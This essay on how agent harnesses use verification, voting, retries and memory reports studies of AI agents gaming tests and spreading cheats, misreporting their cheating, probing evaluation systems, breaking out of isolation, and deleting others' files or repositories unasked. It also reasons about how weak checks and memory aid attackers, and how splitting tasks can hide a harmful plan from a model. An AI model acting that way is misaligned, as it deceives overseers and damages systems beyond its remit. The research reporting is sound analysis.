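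Self-review, in which the model rereads its own work, is generally the weakest check. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed, on average, 64.5 per cent of the time to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the same errors appeared as someone else's. Forcing the model to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced this blind spot by 89 per cent, which suggests that the model had the ability to correct itself but wasn't using it. Lu and colleagues suggest that a separate round of self-review also adds little because recent models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of outputs from Qwen3 models, but in only 1 or 2 per cent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

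This ranking is only rough. A good critic can beat a thin set of tests, particularly if the critic can run things for itself.

### Seventeen ways to make a coding agent check its work

Most of these experiments examine one kind of check in isolation. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 verification designs inside working agents, using seven models from Chinese developers. The tests used about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software projects. The researchers planned to run each task three times with every combination of model and design. Without added verification, the agents solved 55.1 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks.

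The designs fall into four layers, according to when the check happens and who does it. The table gives each layer's range of average gains in percentage points, and cost as a multiple of the cost without added verification.

| Layer | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Cost | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start to run and inspect the work (2 designs) | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
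| Reminders during the work (3 designs) | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| A gate that sends the agent back to check when it tries to finish (8 designs) | 0.7 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 if the gate rejects the work | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 if the gate rejects the work |
| Review by a separate critic (4 designs) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Reminders could help a lot because agents rarely checked their edits without them. On Terminal-Bench, unassisted agents followed only 6 to 14 per cent of their file-editing turns with a recognisable check before the next edit, depending on the model. Reminders also shortened the agents' output, which sometimes saved money.

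The gates achieved a similar result at a higher cost. When a gate rejected work by default, agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps and nearly always changed some files, whether or not anything was wrong with them. A cheaper gate, which prompted a recheck earlier in the run, raised scores by an average of 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.1 points on SWE-bench, at 1.13 and 1.20 times the baseline cost.

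Verification made an agent worse in many cases, which the averages don't show. Counting the two benchmarks separately, 47 of the 182 pairings of a model with one of the 13 self-checking designs scored below the baseline, compared with 5 of the 56 pairings with a separate critic. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code fell below its baseline most often, including under 10 of the 13 self-checking designs on Terminal-Bench. The largest single drop was DeepSeek V4-Flash's 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench, under a gate that prompted it to run and check its work. DeepSeek V4-Pro lost 9.2 points on SWE-bench under a gate that prompted it to inspect its changes, though it never fell below its baseline on Terminal-Bench.

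Some of these declines are surely noise. Each figure comes from about 90 runs, so one run going the other way moves it by about a point, and a difference of a few points for a single model means little. But the individual runs show how checking can do damage. When told to verify its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a code repository to test the set-up from scratch, which also removed the deployment mechanism. Kimi tested a deployment by publishing dummy content and never removed it. Without the instruction to verify, each model passed the same task.

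The critic avoids this danger because it may run checks but not change the work. It starts with no memory of the task, receives the requirements and access to the agent's files, and reports problems for the agent to fix. In one run, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared the job finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed, and the agent fixed the fault. Without the critic, the same model ran its own tests and still failed.

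Zhang and colleagues used a single critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less per token than six of the seven models it reviewed. Kimi, which self-checking had often hurt, gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points on SWE-bench with this critic. But on Terminal-Bench the biggest gains went to Qwen3.7-Max, a model from the critic's own family, which doesn't fit well with Lu and colleagues' finding about families. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues' critics could only read an answer, while Qwen3.7-Plus could run it.

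Additional review raised scores slightly. On Terminal-Bench, the score was 62.7 per cent with one review, at $0.47 per run, 65.8 per cent with four critics working independently, at $0.62, and 66.1 per cent with four successive rounds of review, at $0.77. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by almost 11 points but lowered Kimi's by more than 2. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to compare 18 kinds of visual and interactive work, such as games and dashboards, made with and without verification. Participants preferred the independently reviewed versions by 13 to 24 points, while instructions and reminders made the work slightly worse on average.

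A rise from 55 to 65 per cent is much smaller than the rise from 12 to 98 per cent in the calculation. The critic reviewed the work only near the end and missed some problems. The baseline agents could already run tests and read error messages, so the comparison measures the effect of adding another check to a harness that already had some. Some tasks are also too hard for a model even when someone clearly points out what is wrong. The study supports the claim that a harness can make the same model noticeably more reliable at a modest price, but it doesn't show a harness making an unreliable model dependable.

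### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The theory behind that stronger claim dates from the era of vacuum-tube computers. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could work correctly when each of its parts sometimes fails. His basic method was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the majority's result. If three machines are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and fail independently, at least two of them are wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Taking a majority of three at every step of the 20-step task would raise the chance of success from 12 to 57 per cent. This method takes far more work than a perfect check and achieves less, but it doesn't require anyone who can recognise a right answer.

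The device that counts the votes is also made of parts that fail, and the final result can't be more reliable than the last part it passes through. Von Neumann showed that if each part fails more than one time in six, repeated voting only brings the result closer to a coin toss. Below that threshold, a suitable design can keep the error low and steady however long the chain of operations. His most powerful scheme carried every signal on a large bundle of lines and repeatedly pulled the lines back toward the majority value. With parts that failed 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctioned in about 3 per cent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. To run for eight hours between errors, a computer with 2,500 tubes would have needed about 14,000 copies of everything, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time. He also assumed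 that a part's chance of failure never varies, which he called "unrealistic".

A language model is an unreliable part of this sort, but it is easy to copy. *Odds Law* (2026) applies von Neumann's reasoning to problem-solving by AI, with the verifier in place of his component. A verifier's strength depends on how much more often it accepts correct work than incorrect work. The check that misses one error in five accepts all correct steps and a fifth of the wrong ones, a ratio of 5, so it turns odds of 9 to 1 that a step is right into odds of 45 to 1. A second check of the same quality would make them 225 to 1. With unlimited tries, the chance of completing all 20 steps would be 64 per cent with one check, 92 per cent with two and 98 per cent with three. A harness can therefore combine mediocre verifiers into a strong one, but only if they don't all miss the same errors.

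### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate quickly fell to zero as disks were added. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves, and counted a single wrong move as failure.

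Their harness split the task into individual moves and sent each one to a fresh request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each request contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but not the long history of earlier moves, so there was little to confuse the model. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the harness included both in the next request.

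For each move, the harness collected at least three answers and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

where p is the model's success rate on a single move. At one error in a thousand, which is roughly the level that Meyerson and colleagues measured, a model without voting has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first thousand moves, and no realistic chance of a million. A required lead of two votes would give about a 35 per cent chance of completing the whole puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent.

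The harness also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair them. Both problems tended to mean that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, which made errors more likely to coincide across votes. Discarding these answers barely changed the average error rate but reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The system then solved the puzzle without a mistake. Most moves needed only three votes, though one took 18 rounds.

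The total number of votes grew only slightly faster than the length of the task. If one vote in a thousand is wrong, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer, so a lead of four would cover a task about a thousand times as long as a lead of three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows as s ln s. Von Neumann's method scales similarly. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), a reliable version of a circuit with N parts needs a size proportional to N log N.

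This low cost depends on very small steps. If each request covered several moves, two answers would have to match on every move to count as votes for the same result, and the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per request. When the steps are small enough, a less accurate model may be the better choice. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini would have cost far more overall than GPT-4.1 mini, despite its lower error rate per move.

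The puzzle suits the method unusually well, however. The prompt supplied a known procedure for solving it. Every move is about equally hard and has one correct answer, so the harness could count votes by looking for exact matches. A few lines of text describe the whole situation, which doesn't change during voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program could solve the puzzle in moments. They distinguish between carrying out a plan and having the insight to make one, and they tested only the first. Breaking into a network requires a good deal of insight, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. Voting can't help much where the model's most common answer is wrong, or where every answer is different.

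A version that divides up the task itself gave promising results in early trials on multiplying large numbers, another problem with a known procedure. Nobody yet knows how many harmful tasks could be divided this way. Meyerson and colleagues expect the approach to be safer than building more powerful models, since each request gives a small model a narrow job that people can inspect and confine. That depends on whether the person running the harness wants the work inspected. Someone with a harmful plan could use the same division to hide the plan from the model, because a request for one small step may contain nothing the model would refuse.

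## Where automated checking fails

A verifier that makes a good agent dependable can be almost useless to an agent that rarely succeeds. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of correct results and 5 per cent of wrong ones. For the agent in the 20-step task, which got each step right 90 per cent of the time, more than 99 per cent of the accepted steps would be right. If an agent is right only 1 per cent of the time, 100 of every 10,000 results are correct, and the verifier accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 16 per cent of the 590 accepted results are correct.

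A wrong result that the verifier accepts is a false pass. Retries can't reduce the share of false passes here, because a retry loop stops at the first accepted result, and that result has a 16 per cent chance of being correct whether it came on the second attempt or the two-hundredth. If p is the agent's success rate, a the share of correct results that the verifier accepts and b the share of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted result is correct is

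p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The table keeps a at 95 per cent and varies the other two.

| Agent's success rate | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong results | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

An agent that seldom succeeds therefore needs a much stricter verifier than an agent that often succeeds. False alarms are likewise common when agents search for software flaws, because most code they examine has no serious flaw.

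### The limit on retries

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how false passes limit what language models can gain from retries. They asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its code passed the tests. As the verifier, they used the few tests that come with each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of hidden tests to find the false passes. For example, one problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

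Weaker models had more false passes. For some of them, the accepted programs were correct less often than the first attempts of GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, so no number of retries could raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's.

More attempts could even make results worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The models solved the easy problems in their first few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. Results declined much more slowly for some families of models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not identify why. Most of the false passes came from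 problems with poor tests.

Lu and colleagues later found that a check's precision matters more with ten tries than with three, as the argument would lead us to expect. The models that Stroebl and colleagues tested are now old, but the limit depends on the success rate and the verifier, so it still applies when a newer model attempts a task it seldom solves.

The argument applies only to fresh attempts judged by a fixed verifier. But a harness can raise p by returning error messages to the model, or lower b by adding new tests. The limit also does not apply when b is zero, as it is for a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line.

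### When the agent and the verifier make the same mistake

A second verifier helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. In the example with a 1 per cent success rate, adding a second verifier as good as the first would raise the share of accepted results that are correct from 16 to 78 per cent if the two make mistakes independently. If the second also accepts half of the wrong results that got past the first, the share rises only to 27 per cent, and if it accepts all of them, the share doesn't rise.

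When an agent writes its own tests, the same mistake can easily end up in both the code and the tests. Suppose the agent that repaired the billing program works from the mistaken assumption that the shop keeps the sales tax when a customer returns an item. Its refund code will keep the tax, its test will check that the tax is kept, and the code will pass. Researchers can also miss errors by reusing tests. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would not have seen the false passes if they had used the original tests both to accept programs and to score them.

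The simplest arrangement is to have the model that did the work judge it too. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested this in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, using a simulated shop where agents change orders, handle returns and deal with payment disputes. When an agent finished, the harness showed the same model up to eight of the latest messages, each cut to 300 characters, and asked whether the job was complete. The benchmark's hidden scoring determined which jobs were actually complete.

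Of 229 runs, 92 were correct and 137 were wrong. The verifier rejected 83 of the wrong results and 16 of the correct ones. It cut false passes from 57.21 to 20.96 per cent of runs and added less than a cent to the cost of each run. A fuller harness, which added planning, repair and memory, prevented hardly any more false passes, and its extra cost was about 12 times the verifier's.

The check improves accuracy a lot for the money, but many errors still get through. About 61 per cent of the results the verifier accepted were correct, compared with about 41 per cent without the check. The verifier accepted about 83 per cent of correct results and 35 per cent of wrong ones. If those rates held on a much harder task, where the agent succeeded 1 per cent of the time, only about 2 per cent of the accepted results would be correct.

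It isn't clear how many of the missed errors came from a mistake that the agent and the verifier shared. The verifier could not open the shop's database, so a different model reading the same messages might have missed many of them too. The results also varied widely between models. The check was less selective in a smaller airline trial, where it again rejected 61 per cent of wrong results but also rejected 7 of the 17 correct ones.

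### When the test measures something else

Even a test that works as intended may not measure what its user wants. SWE-bench Verified counts a software repair as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes go into it, have more demanding standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written repairs, so some of their rejections reflect mere differences of opinion. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests.

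The maintainers rejected some repairs because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other repairs broke something elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

Part of this gap would not matter to an attacker, who doesn't have to maintain an exploit for years and can break into a server just as well with untidy code. The repairs that didn't work are more relevant, because they show that passing a project's tests is weaker evidence of success than it looks.

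Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects sometimes reject valid solutions, because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change. A retry loop usually needs only a few more attempts to get past such a test. But if a faulty test rejects every correct solution, the only way to pass is to submit an incorrect one.

### When the agent games the test

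In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents for reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each programming problem deliberately included one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, cheated 7 per cent of the time. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was missing. Many harnesses apply a similar rule by keeping an agent working until its tests pass.

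Cheating also spread from one agent to another. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A better verifier did not solve the problem. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that was nearly always marked as rejected. Every correct program had failed the faulty test, and the rejected cheat gave agents an example of code that passed it. A harness that shows a model its earlier failures to help it learn may therefore also show it how to cheat.

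Warnings helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the record had already marked as accepted. The model also mattered, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid used only programming problems with a single faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

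The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker uses a broader set of tasks and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0 and 18.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen respectively. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports from the same tracker that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, four open-weight models in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

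These figures are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan also counts an agent as cheating if it crosses a boundary it should have respected, so not every case is a false pass. The ranking may depend on the test. Vaid cites an experiment by another team in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Retries make even a low rate of cheating matter. Suppose an agent solves a hard task honestly in 1 per cent of attempts, cheats its way past the test in 4 per cent and fails the test in the rest. A loop that retries until an attempt passes will return a cheat four times out of five, or every time if the agent can't solve the task honestly at all.

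People can't rely on agents to report their own cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer. When AISI later asked them about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and they sometimes cheated even when it did. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway. Faisal reports that the OpenAI agents that broke out of isolation in July 2026 were also looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scoring program.

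AISI used another model to read the records of each run and find these attempts, and considers its counts a lower bound. It found no clear link between how capable models are and how often they cheat, and concludes that training methods matter as well as ability. But a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, even if it cheats at the same rate.

### Fast and slow feedback

How much this limits a harness depends on the kind of work. Retries help most when an agent can find out quickly and reliably whether a step succeeded.

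Software attacks often meet both conditions. A stolen password either opens an account or doesn't, and the agent knows within seconds. In AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the agent has to find a hidden string of characters that it could hardly guess. Zero Energy is a more realistic test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its tests there, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. GPT-5.6 Sol would have received feedback as quickly as the other models, so fast feedback was not enough by itself. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the public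 versions may get less far.

An agent that answers a medical question gets much less feedback, because it can't test its advice on a patient. That may be why AISI found that every model's score on HealthBench stopped rising within the usual token budget. But the scores may also have stopped rising because a written answer doesn't take much work. Such answers are also only indirect evidence about biological work in a laboratory.

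Laboratory work has a strong verifier, the experiment itself, but experiments are slow. A software test that takes a minute can run 1,440 times a day. If an experiment takes two weeks and each one depends on the result of the last, a laboratory can run 26 in a year. Experiments also use up materials and skilled people's time, and a failure may not show whether the idea was wrong or someone made a mistake in the procedure.

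OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, showed evidence of binding across five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to the news site UA.News (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026).

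At that rate, a batch of 20 designs would have a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one that binds, if the designs succeed or fail independently. A laboratory can therefore make up for slow feedback by testing many candidates at once. But a harness can produce more designs with almost no extra work, while the laboratory has to make and test each one. Binding is also a proxy, since a protein that binds to its target may still be useless as a medicine. And testing in batches doesn't help much when each stage of a project depends on the one before, because the laboratory can't start the next stage until it knows what worked.

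### When wrong results don't matter

The case against weak verifiers assumes that false passes are costly. Zhang, Xu and Chen make this explicit in a formula for the value of adding a part to a harness:

V × (rise in success rate) + L × (fall in false-pass rate) − added cost

V is the value of a success and L is the loss from a false pass. In their shop, adding planning help was more valuable than adding the verifier when L was low, and less valuable when L was high. L is high for a bank that wrongly closes a customer's account, but close to zero for a criminal who can throw away an exploit that doesn't work. Stroebl and colleagues' reason for limiting the number of attempts doesn't apply to the criminal, because a false pass is then no worse than a failure.

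Even a weak verifier can be useful to an attacker. In the example at the start, one accepted result in six is correct, compared with one in a hundred before checking. Suppose the defender notices 20 per cent of failed attempts and the attack ends the first time one is noticed. By the earlier detection formula, an attacker who tries every result on the target has about a 5 per cent chance of getting in before being noticed, while one who tries only the accepted results has about a 49 per cent chance. This works only if the attacker can check results privately, for example on their own copy of the target's software.

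The target can serve as the final verifier. If an exploit gives the attacker control of a server, it has worked, however poor the earlier tests were. But each check is an attack that the defender may notice, and a defender can set up decoy systems that seem to let intruders in. Getting in may also not achieve what the attacker wants. An agent might report that it has stolen a company's customer records when it has copied a file of made-up names used for testing.

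An agent can cause harm without producing a correct result. In Zhang, Xu and Chen's shop, the verifier ran after the agent had finished, so rejecting a result did not reverse a refund or restore a cancelled order. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent was told to free up space in shared file storage. According to Faisal, it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. AISI once gave a model a cyber task that a set-up error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

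An agent that fakes success or wanders off the task is of little use to someone who wants it to carry out a plan, but it is more worrying to the owners of nearby systems than an agent that stays on task. A high failure rate doesn't make them safer if the failures include deleted files and attempted break-ins.

The reply is much weaker for harms that depend on something working. An attacker who has to complete a long series of steps can't just tolerate false passes, because later steps build on them. A faulty biological design will usually do nothing, and finding that out takes an experiment. Someone with a laboratory and the training to use it can reject bad designs and carry on, but someone without that training may not be able to tell a bad design from a badly run experiment, and could spend months on a false pass.

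## Memory that carries over between attempts

By default, an agent starts its twentieth attempt at a task with no more information than it had at the start of its first. Using a language model doesn't change what it learned in training. Beyond that training, the model has only the text of the current request, which can be no longer than a limit called the context window. Within an attempt, the model can use earlier steps only because the harness resends the record of them with each request. When the attempt ends, the harness discards that record.

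Long records cause problems even before they reach the limit. Macedo notes that as the history grows, useful information gets diluted and the model performs worse.

### How a harness supplies memory

Suppose the billing agent has to repair every tax calculation in the shop's software, and the record of its work approaches the limit. The harness can ask the model to summarise the record and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic's developer guidance describes a lighter method, in which the harness drops old tool results that the agent could fetch again, such as the contents of a file, and keeps only a note that the agent fetched them. Anthropic reports that clearing old material improved its agents' performance on complex searches by 29 per cent, and by 39 per cent when the agents could also write notes of their own. The conference organiser AI Engineer notes that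 Anthropic published neither the baseline score nor the sample size, so these gains are hard to interpret.

A summary helps the agent finish the current attempt, but to help later attempts the harness needs persistent memory, usually in files. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can create, read, update and delete files in a folder that outlasts the session. The billing agent might save a note that refunds depend on the line it first deleted. On a new attempt a week later, it could read that note and avoid the same mistake. When there are too many notes to send to the model at once, the harness can search for those that best match the new task.

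An agent can also save a procedure. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes agents that write tests, small tools and whole workflows and keep them for reuse. The billing agent could save a script that replays yesterday's orders and compares the totals, then run it in later attempts instead of working out the check again. Written lessons and saved procedures both go back to 2023. An agent called Reflexion wrote down why it had failed and read its notes before trying again, and Voyager, which played Minecraft, built a library of programs that had worked.

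Agents can learn from each other by sharing notes in a folder, a database or a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used. A lead agent can also give tasks to helper agents and keep only their conclusions. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's advice, a helper may use tens of thousands of tokens and report back in 1,000 to 2,000.

### What learning does to retries

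At a constant 5 per cent, 20 attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, so that the chances run from 5 per cent on the first attempt to 24 per cent on the twentieth. The chance that all 20 fail is then

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.93 × … × 0.76 ≈ 0.04

and the chance of at least one success is 96 per cent. Ten attempts with learning do about as well as 20 without it. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs about 9 attempts on average instead of 20, which at $10 an attempt cuts the cost of a success from $200 to about $92.

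The rate of learning here is an illustrative assumption, and real learning is unlikely to be so steady. Finding a working password could raise an attacker's chance of success from 5 per cent to near certainty, while the agent might learn nothing from ten failures that all had the same cause.

Learning from failures helps an attacker less when a defender can notice them. Against the defender who notices 20 per cent of failures, raising the agent's chance of success by one percentage point after each failure increases its chance of getting in before being noticed only from 21 to 29 per cent, because the attack usually ends before the agent has learned much.

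### The same model with and without memory

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave agents a stream of 684 tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. After each task, the model judged whether it had succeeded and wrote up to three short strategies or warnings. For each new task, the harness supplied the notes from the most similar earlier task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5 per cent of the tasks without memory and 48.8 per cent with it. On the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, its success rate rose from 34.2 to 38.8 per cent. With memory, the agents took fewer steps on the websites, and total token use rose by only about 4 per cent, including judging and note-taking. A small open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B, also improved, from 17.1 to 24.1 per cent on the shopping tasks.

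On those shopping tasks, combining memory with retries raised completion more than either did alone. With one attempt per task, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0 per cent of tasks without memory and 49.7 per cent with it. With five attempts, it completed 52.4 per cent at least once without memory and 62.1 per cent with it. The five attempts at a task ran in parallel, so the model could use lessons from earlier tasks but not from failed attempts at the same task.

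Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested a set of notes that grows by small additions. After each task, the model wrote short entries on what it had learned, and ordinary code merged them into the notes. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email, DeepSeek-V3.1's average score rose from 42.4 to 56.1 per cent. The model had no answer key and relied on signs such as whether its code ran. Starting with notes from practice tasks raised the score to 59.5 per cent. In a related test, the notes roughly doubled the text the model read per task, from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens. However, much of that text was the same each time, and providers charge less for repeated text. In a trial with GPT-5.1, this discount cut the cost of input by 83 per cent.

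A model can use notes written by another model. In a test by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled financial documents about equally well with lessons it had drawn itself (78.3 per cent) and with lessons drawn by GPT-5.1 (78.5 per cent). *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also reports passing notes from strong models to weaker ones, with some loss of performance.

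Both teams were testing methods of their own. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared several teams' methods on newer models and found less benefit. They used six kinds of work, each a series of related problems with hidden regularities for the agent to discover. Each system worked through the series once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

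(score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, captured 25.4 per cent. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history captured 20.1 per cent at $18.40 per run, while the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* captured 8.6 per cent at $62.80. Another memory system, Mem0, did as well as the full history at about the same price. Keeping the full history is therefore hard to beat while it fits in the context window, but the series were only tens of problems long, and the history of a longer one might not fit.

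The benefit also varied by task. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 captured 44 per cent of the possible improvement on questions about an unfamiliar database, where it could learn how the tables were laid out. The top-ranked system gained very little from experience at poker. This suggests that memory may be especially useful to an attacker who keeps returning to one network, since much of what a failed attempt reveals there is factual, such as which passwords don't work.

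Most of these results concern lessons carried over to different tasks. When agents retried the same task, the gains were modest. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 combinations of harness and model on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and let the agents keep their notes throughout. Telling an agent what was wrong with a failed submission and allowing one revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), retries added 0.9 to 4.9 points for agents with memory. Those agents retried 11 to 35 per cent of their failures, so forcing a retry after every failure might produce larger gains.

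### When memory makes an agent worse

A false note can do more harm than a failed attempt, because later attempts may rely on it. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt, and each failure has a 10 per cent chance of producing a note that wrongly rules out the only approach that works. If the agent always follows such a note, the earlier detection formula applies, with the false note in place of the alarm. The agent would have only a 34 per cent chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts it made. Without memory, it would almost certainly succeed eventually. A harness can guard against this by running some attempts without the notes.

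*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) also describes how a mistaken rule in an agent's notes shapes later attempts, whose records then lead the agent to write the same rule again. The paper compared a harness that stored rules with one that kept only the records of past attempts and wrote new guidance for each task, which it then discarded. On simulated household tasks, the open-weight model Llama-4-Scout succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time with stored rules, 54.7 per cent with temporary guidance and 29.3 per cent without any memory.

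Stronger models coped better. With ExpeL, an older system that also stores general rules, Llama-4-Scout's success rate fell from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's rose from 70.4 to 88.0 per cent. *Push Your Agent* (2026) found a similar difference when agents kept notes within a single long task. The notes raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 30.6 to 47.2 per cent but did not help the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Memory may therefore help weak models least, although Gemma's gains in *ReasoningBank* are an exception.

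Some false notes arise because the agent records a failure as a success. *From Language to Action* (2026) found no clear benefit from memory in a robot agent, and suggests such errors as the reason, since the agent relied on its own belief about whether past runs had worked. Ouyang and colleagues found their method more tolerant of these errors. Their model judged its own success correctly only 72.7 per cent of the time, and results were similar with simulated judges that were 70 to 90 per cent accurate. But when Zhang, Hu and colleagues' agent labelled financial documents with no reliable sign of whether it was right, taking notes as it went lowered its accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent.

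Accurate notes can become outdated. Halfway through the database task, Asawa and colleagues renamed tables and changed how the data was stored, so some of what the agents had learned was no longer true. They report that leading systems often kept using early mistaken conclusions even after feedback that their answers were wrong. A defender who changes passwords or moves servers between attacks might mislead an attacker's agent in the same way.

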